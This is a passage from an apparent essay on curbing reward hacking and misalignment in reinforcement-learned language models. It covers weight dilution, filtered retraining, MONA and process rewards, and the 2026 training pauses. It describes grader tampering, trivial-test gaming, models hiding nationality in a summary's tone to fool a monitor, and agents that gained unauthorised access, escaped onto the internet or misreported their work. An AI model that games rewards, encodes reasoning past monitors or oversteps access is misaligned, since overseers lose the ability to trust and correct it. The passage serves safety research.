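At a 30% share, the Llama model kept nearly half of the narrow behaviour it was trained on but only about a sixth of the broad misalignment that came as a side effect. In the main experiment, with four adapters, broad misalignment fell significantly further than the narrow behaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the narrow behaviour fell significantly further in none. The mixtures add unrelated weights, so they don't follow the exact path back to the starting model, but a control that only shrank the adapter gave results in the same direction.

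Zhou and Rodolà traced the difference to redundancy. When they kept a random 60% of an adapter's weights, about 30% of the narrow behaviour survived in the Qwen model and 20% in the Llama model, but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment survived. The adapters seemed to store the directly trained behaviour in several overlapping ways and the broad misalignment in fewer.

How encouraging this is depends on whether the unwanted disposition is more like a directly trained skill or a side effect of training. If a model learned to cheat because cheating earned reward, training taught it the cheating as directly as the skill. Any broader misalignment that followed would be a side effect, and dilution might remove that first and leave the cheating. A developer who checked only for general bad behaviour would then be falsely reassured, which is the danger Zhou and Rodolà warn about with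 their own models.

The effect of averaging also depends on what the model is averaged with. When both adapters carried broad misalignment, an equal mixture kept 95% of it in the Qwen model and 92% in the Llama model. Averaging several reinforcement-learned models would therefore do little to remove a habit they all learned from similar flawed graders.

### Why rare behaviour might fade first

An idealised case gives another reason why skill and disposition could fall at different rates. Suppose that interpolating the weights also interpolates the log-probabilities of the model's answers. If π₀ is the base model and training reached the optimum for a KL penalty of β, the point at α is proportional to

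π₀^(1−α) · [π₀ exp(r/β)]^α = π₀ exp(αr/β)

Training with a penalty of β/α would have produced this model, so moving halfway back has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In the earlier example, doubling β cut the exploit's share from 96% to 13%.

Other behaviours follow the same rule, which averages the log-odds of the two endpoints. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Behaviour | Base model | After training | Halfway back |
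|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a moderately hard problem | 15% | 80% | 46% |
| Solving a very hard problem | 0.1% | 80% | 6% |
| Using an exploit that was rare at first | 0.1% | 96% | 13% |
| Using an exploit that was common at first | 15% | 80% | 46% |
| Refusing a dangerous request | 1% | 99% | 50% |

In this idealisation, how quickly something fades depends mostly on how rare it was in the base model, not on whether it is good or bad. Yue and colleagues found that base models could already solve most of what their trained versions solved. This would favour interpolation, since those skills should survive fairly well. Abilities that only long reinforcement learning produces would fade fastest. Real networks need not follow the rule, so developers would still have to measure both curves.

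### Diluting the safety training too

The last row of the table describes a practical problem. A released model's weights are shaped by both outcome-based reinforcement learning and training that makes the model helpful and discourages harmful behaviour. Moving the weights back towards the base model weakens the effects of both.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured this with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly having it generate several responses, then fine-tuning it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Averaging its weights with those from before this training recovered much of the loss. It also gave a better trade-off between reward and abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early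 and penalising changes to the weights. But the reward fell as the older version's share grew. Lin and colleagues accepted this loss in exchange for the recovered abilities, but for a safety plan, the reward represents the good behaviour that developers want to keep.

The training that followed o3's capability stage almost stopped the model from falsifying a log. Moving the released model back towards its base could undo that improvement, but nobody has reported what would happen.

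One way around the problem is to dilute the capability training before doing the safety training. Another is to average the model with a safer relative instead of the base model. *Rewarded soups* (2023) similarly interpolates between models fine-tuned on different rewards, which sometimes worked better than training on the combined reward. Zhou and Rodolà also found that mixing in a strongly aligning adapter at its natural scale, with a share of only 10%, removed both the narrow and the broad misbehaviour.

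A developer who saved the weights before and after the capability stage could also subtract part of that stage's change from the final model, though this can have side effects. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) subtracted the weight changes for single skills from models that control robots. The targeted skill stayed suppressed, but it was hard to keep the effect from spreading to other skills.

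### Whether skill and disposition separate

The most serious objection to dilution is that the same learned circuits may produce both the skill and the disposition, in which case no value of α will remove the disposition and keep the skill. Researchers have begun to test this by intervening inside models.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful advice. They looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to misalignment. In each version, they replaced the output of five of these heads with their output in the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the version trained on medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the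 extreme-sports version, and the answers remained as coherent as before. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers reduced misalignment much less.

This suggests that a targeted edit could do better than moving every weight back by the same proportion. But the test was small. The main comparison used nine prompts, and the capability check used only 30 mathematics questions. The models had also learned through supervised training.

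Evidence on reward hacking itself comes from steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern of internal activity while a model runs. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a pattern associated with a task going badly. On an impossible programming task where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting small amounts of this pattern cut the rate to as low as 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible every time, so it had not just lost the ability to notice the opportunity to cheat. When it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts.

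At twice the largest small dose, the model's abilities began to decline, with accuracy falling by 5.8 percentage points on the GSM8K word problems and by 3.7 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That fits a disposition that overlaps with skill but can be reduced considerably before skill suffers. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, also reduced reward hacking without a correspondingly large loss of capability. Their steering patterns, derived from coding tasks, worked in other areas too.

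*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on two models that had already been given a character, the first through assigned rules and the second through rules grounded in values. After training on deliberately hackable tasks, the first model cheated 52% of the time and the second 13% on a coding benchmark whose tests can be passed only by cheating. After training on ordinary coding tasks, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. Practising coding for reward evidently doesn't have to produce much cheating. But the hackable training also improved the models' honest performance on the same benchmark once its tests were fixed, so one run can teach both cheating and coding skill. These results don't show whether a developer could then remove only the cheating.

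*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as a drift in the main directions of the weight updates. Its method substantially delays hacking by keeping updates close to a trusted set of directions. If hacking and skill lie in partly different directions, simple interpolation is a crude remedy because it shrinks the update equally in every direction.

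The evidence therefore suggests that a specific habit, such as cheating on tests, can be partly separated from a model's skills. We can infer much less from it about the property that matters most to the predictor plans, whether a model selects its outputs for their results. A model that debugs a program over 40 steps has to choose actions that lead to a working program. Selecting actions by their results may be most of the skill in such tasks, in which case diluting it would make the model worse at them.

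### Retraining on filtered outputs

In retraining, developers collect outputs from the reinforcement-learned model, discard the ones they don't want and fine-tune the base model on the rest. The base model learns to predict this fixed set of text one token at a time, as in pretraining, and receives no reward. DeepSeek included a similar step when it trained R1.

The student can learn a lot this way. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the student matched that model's balance between accuracy on the new task and retention of earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training on text produced by reinforcement learning can substantially reduce forgetting.

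But returning to token-by-token training doesn't restore everything that pretraining provided. The text no longer comes from people, and if developers keep only successful attempts, they have selected it for its results. Lin and colleagues did RLHF this way, repeatedly generating responses, keeping the best and fine-tuning on them. Even a student that only predicts would be predicting an agent's successful outputs, so the safety benefit has to come mainly from how those outputs are filtered.

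A filter can remove what a reviewer or program can recognise, such as edited tests, remarks about graders or o3's odd vocabulary. Discarding the whole attempt is probably better than deleting the offending sentence, because a student trained on the edited attempt might learn to reach the same decision without writing down the reason.

Some bad examples will get through the filter. If 10% of the successful attempts involve cheating and the filter catches 80% of those, then 92 of every 100 attempts remain, and two of them involve cheating. A student that imitated this text perfectly would cheat about 2.2% of the time. That is a large improvement, but further reinforcement learning with the same flawed grader could amplify the remaining cheating. A filter also does little against habits that no single output reveals, such as a slight preference for arguments that graders like.

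Retraining can reduce variety as well. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) examines a related method in which a model acts as its own teacher after seeing one of its correct solutions. The teacher tends to favour attempts that resemble this example, which is usually a common type of solution, so common solutions become more common. On science questions and a path-finding task, the resulting models matched or beat reinforcement learning on average accuracy but found fewer distinct solutions. This loss of variety is a problem for a predictor, because its probabilities should cover everything that might plausibly come next.

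### What can pass through a filter

A trait might also pass through text with no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) to find out when it works. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In some settings, the student then named the teacher's animal far more often when asked for its favourite.

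The effect was fragile. In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

That is reassuring for a developer who retrains a whole base model, but it doesn't settle the matter. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Also, the traits in Nief and colleagues' experiments came from instructions, not reinforcement learning.

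According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes from teacher to student through the few tokens where their predictions would differ. Training without those tokens eliminated the effect. This loses nothing useful when the training data is lists of numbers. In reasoning text, however, the tokens where the reinforcement-learned model differs from the base model are also the ones that teach the new skill, so the objection about shared circuits also applies to the training data.

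### Where the student starts

Training the reinforcement-learned model on more ordinary text would avoid using its outputs as training data. Lin and colleagues tried something similar by mixing pretraining text into RLHF. Even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, this did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suggest this was because the text covered only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

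*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives another reason to prefer starting again from the base model. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained small models on both wanted and unwanted material, such as English and Korean, then trained one of them to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The match became almost perfect, but a little further training on Korean quickly restored the ability. A model trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned Korean much more slowly, at about the same rate as the model that had never seen it.

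More training on ordinary text could likewise make a reinforcement-learned model write like a base model while its weights still held much of what reinforcement learning added. A base model never had those changes, so in this respect it is closer to Lee and colleagues' fresh student. But it has already learned from human text how people cheat and deceive, so it isn't blank. Lee and colleagues tested abilities, not dispositions, and dispositions may be easier or harder to remove.

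A compromise between the two starting points is to take a model that already suppresses the unwanted ability, shrink its weights, add random noise and train the damaged model to recover its previous outputs. More damage made the removal more durable but took more computing power to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

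## Limiting reinforcement learning to short horizons and judged steps

Anchoring and dilution keep the reward the same but limit how far it moves the model. Developers could instead change which actions a reward can reinforce. Many worrying plans begin with a step that looks harmless, or even lowers the immediate reward, and raises reward only later. Reinforcement learning strengthens that first step only if the training method credits it with the later reward. Shortening the horizon, which is the number of later steps that can affect the credit for an action, removes the incentive to take that first step.

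Suppose an agent has a ten-step task. At step 1 it can tamper with the program that will grade it, which lowers its reward by 0.1 because it delays the real work. At step 10 the altered program awards an extra 1 in reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, so tampering gets a credit of −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 and becomes more likely. If the method credits each action only with its immediate reward, tampering gets −0.1 and becomes less likely, even if nobody notices it.

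A softer approach is discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay after the action. With γ at 0.9, the reward at step 10 is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39, at step 1, so tampering still has a net value of 0.29. Tampering stops being worthwhile only when γ falls below about 0.77. If the reward were 10 instead of 1, γ would have to fall below 0.60, whereas a strict cutoff works for a reward of any size.

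### Three separate limits

Terms such as "myopic" and "process-based" cover three limits that people often confuse. One is to keep episodes short. If every attempt ended after five steps, the altered program would never produce a reward. But rewards within those five steps would still reinforce earlier actions, and the grader could still reward results.

Another limit is to block credit between steps. An attempt can then last for thousands of steps, but the action at each step is trained only on that step's reward. The remaining limit is to withhold outcomes from the grader, which judges whether a step looks sensible without seeing what it leads to. Withholding outcomes doesn't stop tampering by itself. If an agent can use step 1 to make the grader more lenient later, ordinary training, which passes credit between steps, will reward step 1 for the lenient judgments.

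The table compares common training methods with one that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In *MONA*, a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a long chain of thought and the answer that follows it count as one step.

| Training | Short episodes | No credit between steps | No outcome signal |
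|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on single replies | Yes | Yes, as there is only one step | Yes, if raters see only the reply |
| Reasoning training on one problem | Yes | Yes, as there is only one step | No |
| Agentic training on outcomes | No | No | No |
| Process rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning | Not necessarily | No | Sometimes |
| MONA | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, apart from a step's own immediate result |

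### How MONA works

Training on immediate reward alone would produce a safe but fairly useless agent. Reading a file before editing it earns nothing at the time, so the agent would have no reason to learn to do it. MONA adds a second reward for this purpose. After each action a in state s, the environment gives an immediate reward rᴵ, which is often zero until the task is finished. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, then estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This estimate is the approval, rᴬ. The agent learns to choose

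π(s) = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)]

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the expected rewards from all later steps. In MONA, any foresight has to come from the overseer.

In the tampering example, suppose ordinary work at step 1 earns no immediate reward and an approval of 0.3. Tampering lowers the immediate reward by 0.1, so it would need an approval above 0.4 to score higher than ordinary work. In an interview with Filan (2025), Lindner, one of MONA's developers, argued that the first step of a hack will usually not get enough approval because it looks odd. An overseer who can't tell what the agent is trying to do can still see no reason to reward the step.

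Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action can benefit from controlling every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can benefit only from controlling the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, but none to make the overseer more gullible for later ones.

The MONA paper also proves that MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from the resulting situation. A perfectly optimised MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed. The agent can therefore outperform humans overall even if the judgments of its individual steps are no better than a human's.

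### The three experiments

To isolate the effect of blocking credit, Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning exactly the same rewards in each main experiment.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes code to pass them. A grading model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but it isn't instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem. The code's score depends on how many of the tests the code passes, and counts ten times as much as the tests' score.

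In an invented example, the reward is 0.1 times the score given to the tests, plus the fraction of them that the model's code passes. Thorough tests score 1, but the code passes only 60% of them, for a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Trivial tests score 0.9 and the code passes them all, for a total of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is higher, while MONA favours the thorough ones because it compares only the first-step rewards, 0.1 and 0.09.

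With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, often all expecting the same output, and code that did little more than return it. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests. The model was already good at coding before either kind of training, so the team had to prompt it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The team thinks this prompt affected the learning in subtle ways.

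Filan questioned how much of this success was due to MONA. If the grader scored only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones at the first step, and MONA would not favor either. Lindner replied that the grading model was probably somewhat biased towards thorough tests despite its instructions, and that a human judge would be too. The method therefore needs an overseer who prefers the honest first step, though a slight preference may be enough because no later reward can outweigh it. If the overseer is indifferent, the result depends on the habits the model already had.

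The second experiment is about hidden reasoning. The model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then uses only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. By design, nationality predicts the right decision every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention or hint of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh woman whom it was supposed to accept earned only slightly more than she spent, and the model presented this as a point in her favour, but it warned that the same figures left an otherwise identical English applicant very little to spare. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply but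 the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about 70%, the most it could get without using nationality.

In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary model still hid the information. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, a developer can't prevent coded reasoning just by not punishing a model for what it writes.

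The third experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the team added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the hack. In this grid, MONA could also remove the hack from an agent that had already learned it.

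### When approval depends on results

In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with a test of whether the summary worked. They gave the summary to a frozen model, let it decide on the loan and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The hack returned, with the agent learning to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model's decision. MONA still blocked credit between the agent's own steps, but the approval now rewarded the first step for the result of the second.

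Approval can be based on anything from pure judgment to observed success. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. The main experiments used a less strict overseer, who judges whether the action will be useful to the agent without watching what the agent does next. Delegating that judgment to a prediction market would be riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval without anyone telling the overseer why. At the far end, the overseer runs the whole task, observes the final reward and passes it back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

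In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) explored part of this range on the grid task. In the original team's released data, the hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA using approval from an exact calculation. Heath replaced that calculation with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval.

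That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Heath also tried most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that learned approval can be too weak to teach the task, but it doesn't settle whether better-trained approval would stay safe.

Ngo objects, in a point Filan put to Lindner, that an overseer who never sees an outcome can still approve a harmful plan. To approve an action, the overseer has to predict where it leads, and that prediction can be wrong. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer foresees a bestseller without realising that it will be propaganda. The overseer then approves the first step of a harmful long-term plan. MONA can only rule out plans whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee, so it can't rule out a harmful plan whose apparent benefits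 win the overseer over.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote code that listed every test input and its required answer, and the team discouraged this with a penalty on long programs. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm by itself, which could mean very short steps for a very capable agent.

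### Rewards for the process

Process rewards, which score the quality of individual steps, are older than MONA and much more widely used. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding final answers took fewer labels to get correct answers, but that getting correct reasoning took feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. They recommended outcome rewards where a complete and reliable check exists and process rewards elsewhere. Lightman and colleagues studied step-level feedback further in 2023.

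The safety case for process rewards concerns long tasks whose results are slow or hard to observe. Someone asking whether to take iron supplements may never find out if the advice was right. But a system could divide the question into finding trials, judging the quality of each and combining their results, and people can demonstrate and check each of these jobs. If every part does a job that makes sense by itself, no part is rewarded for gaming a distant measure of success. This approach is close to Drexler's bounded services and faces similar pressure, because developers can nearly always raise the overall score by training all the parts together for the final result. The parts may then stop doing the jobs people gave them.

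DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A learned model of step quality also led to reward hacking and needed its own retraining. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process rewards as harder to hack than outcome rewards. Which is harder to hack probably depends on how each reward is computed, and DeepSeek's answer-checking program was harder to fool than a learned judge of reasoning.

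Process rewards don't shorten the horizon if training still uses them to reinforce earlier steps. The agent then learns to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward. This happened under ordinary training in the loan experiment, where the model produced clean summaries and a hidden code.

One standard form of process reward leaves the horizon untouched by design. In potential-based shaping, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends, a function Φ estimates how promising each state is, and the agent earns the change in Φ at every step. Without discounting, the reward becomes

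r′ₜ = rₜ + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving only the last value minus the first. If all attempts start in the same state and Φ is zero at the end, every attempt's total changes by the same amount, so tampering remains 0.9 better than not tampering. The extra rewards help the agent find the best strategy sooner without changing which strategy is best. This is useful when the final reward is accurate, but it doesn't correct an inaccurate one. Step scores that don't take this form could change the best strategy, for better or worse.

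### Recent process rewards for agents

Most recent work on agents uses step rewards to better credit individual steps for the final result. *AgentRL* observed in 2025 that reinforcement learning for language models had mostly involved a single interaction with the environment. Over longer tasks, one reward at the end gives the model little information about which of its many actions helped. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewards at every turn sped up training, though they needed tuning for each algorithm. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes methods that score an agent's progress or check its steps against a rubric, and reports that the best combination depends on model size.

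The safety of these methods depends partly on how they score each step. One approach is to restart the agent from each step, let it finish several times and count how often it succeeds. Scoring one attempt at a 40-step task, with 16 completions per step, would take 640 extra runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the approach unreliable, and infeasible for complex, long tasks. It would also violate MONA's rule about approval, because the scores are still based on final outcomes.

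*AttnSR* (2026) avoids the extra runs by tracing the model's attention backwards from the final response to estimate which earlier steps the response drew on. It then reinforces or penalises those steps according to the final result. The method improved performance on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, and used 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. But if the final response drew on an early act of tampering, the method could credit the tampering more precisely than before. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also estimates how much each earlier action contributed to later success.

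Other methods judge steps separately from the final result, then combine the two. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a model score each action based on what happened next, averages several such scores and adds the outcome reward. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks whether recorded evidence supports the agent's intermediate work, because attempts with the same final answer can differ in how well the evidence supports them. Such checks might well catch sloppy or invented reasoning, but training still rewards a plan that passes every check and then exploits the final grader.

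Better credit assignment doesn't seem to prevent reward hacking either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of classic safety problems, where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designers want. Models exploited this difference even before further training. Reinforcement learning widened this difference in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and finer credit assignment did not fix it. This is to be expected, since more accurate credit assignment makes training better at maximising the reward it has, including the flawed parts.

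### Long-horizon behaviour from short-horizon training

A model trained over a short horizon can still act over a long one. A base model does this when it imitates the writing of people who planned ahead. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that agents can plan in the same way. MONA deliberately adds further foresight through its approval.

Developers can also train a model on single steps and call it repeatedly. Whether it can finish long tasks then depends on how reliable each step is. If one step in 100 goes fatally wrong, the model completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If one in 1,000 does, it completes the task 90% of the time. Most mistakes needn't be fatal. In the comments on the post, one of the developers describes an agent that opens a restaurant's menu instead of clicking the booking link. The overseer would approve of going back, so the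 agent should learn to recover and end up inefficient but useful.

*A Practitioner's Guide* also found that agents trained in simpler environments showed promise in more complex ones. Those agents learned from rewards across several turns, so the finding doesn't show how far training on isolated steps would carry over.

Unwanted plans could carry over too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its own goals while working and act to commit its future selves to them. MONA doesn't reward this, but an agent it selects for other reasons might do it anyway. A commenter compared this to an economic model in which each generation maximises only its own welfare but can foresee what the next will do, and may try to limit its choices.

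A myopic agent could also stumble into a long-term hack whose every step happens to look good. The team's own counterexample shows that a longer horizon doesn't always improve long-term performance. In a tiny decision problem, an agent that considers two steps earns a total of −91, while an agent that considers one step earns 91 because its short-sighted choice happens to lead somewhere good. For the same reason, the team cannot prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hack, though they consider finding one by accident much less dangerous than optimising for it.

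MONA therefore restores only some of the safety properties that plans built on predictors and tools lost to outcome rewards. Training a tool this way would give it no incentive to influence its user's later decisions. But training would still reward each recommendation for how good it looks to an overseer, whereas Karnofsky's tool was supposed to report its calculation faithfully. The model would be closer to an RLHF chatbot than to a pure predictor, even if it did long tasks.

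### The competitive cost

A developer who adopts MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. MONA would probably never have learned that move. In Go the reward is perfectly specified, so giving up such moves would bring no benefit. When the reward is flawed, some of the lost strategies would be hacks, and the programming experiment shows that the myopic agent can then be more useful.

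Overseeing each step also takes compute. One commenter imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each, with models debating each action for 10,000 tokens, or 1,000 tokens of judging for every token of action. A developer of MONA replied that a step could contain about 100 such actions and that weaker agents wouldn't need a debate. If each debate stayed the same length, the larger steps alone would reduce the ratio to ten to one.

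The commercial stakes depend on how much customers value long tasks. The best-known measure of the task length models can handle comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human programmer would take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that in May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours and warned that measurements at that level are noisy.

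These figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. The horizon is also much shorter when a higher success rate is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the earlier model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

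The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in those companies' real work, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing.

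METR's horizon also differs from the horizon in training, because it counts hours of human work rather than the later steps that can earn credit for an action. The 180-fold increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 reflects larger models, better data and better software around the models as well as reinforcement learning. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters. Nobody appears to have trained a frontier model with MONA and measured its METR horizon, so the capability lost by using MONA could be a small part of this increase or most of it. Heath's 11.9% suggests the loss could be large if the approval is poor.

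Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and patch reward hacking for the time being and thought the stakes were still low. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes the claim of low stakes harder to accept. Even so, MONA is worth using only if agents learn harmful multi-step plans that overseers miss. Such plans are hard to see, so a developer who waits for clear evidence of them may wait too long. But adopting MONA early means accepting a visible loss of performance while competitors keep training over long horizons, unless companies agree on limits or the law restricts long-horizon agents for everyone.

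## Company decisions and laws that limit reinforcement learning

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their reinforcement learning after their agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. One of OpenAI's agents had also reached the internet from a training task that should have been isolated. Both companies resumed the training once they had better containment and monitoring. Neither promised to use less reinforcement learning, and no law in force appears to require them to. Anyone who wants a lasting limit still has to define it and work out how to check compliance.

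### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some small experimental runs.

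Most of the new requirements concerned the safeguards around training. OpenAI isolated more of its work from the internet and began monitoring all reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. It also said it was improving its reward models to better detect unsafe behaviour. It did not announce any limit on how long attempts could run, on rewards for results or on the total amount of reinforcement learning.

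A case from July bears more directly on horizons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, then restored some of it after building new evaluations, doing more alignment work and monitoring whole attempts. The model's persistence was part of the problem because it created more chances for unwanted actions, but OpenAI responded by supervising long attempts more closely rather than shortening them.

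Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment consists of a training task, the software the model acts in, and the code that computes its reward. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems where models carry out their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

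OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training and internal use of its most capable models. It followed the agent's escape onto the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access.

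Also in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission. But according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model, so it was treating the result as a bad training run.

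Nothing obliges the companies to pause next time. Anthropic once pledged to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), welcomed OpenAI's August pause and argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. On that view, a pause ends when the standard is met. Safety plans built on predictors and tool AI need a standard for the training itself, and the companies did not set one in any of these pauses.

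### Safety cases for training runs

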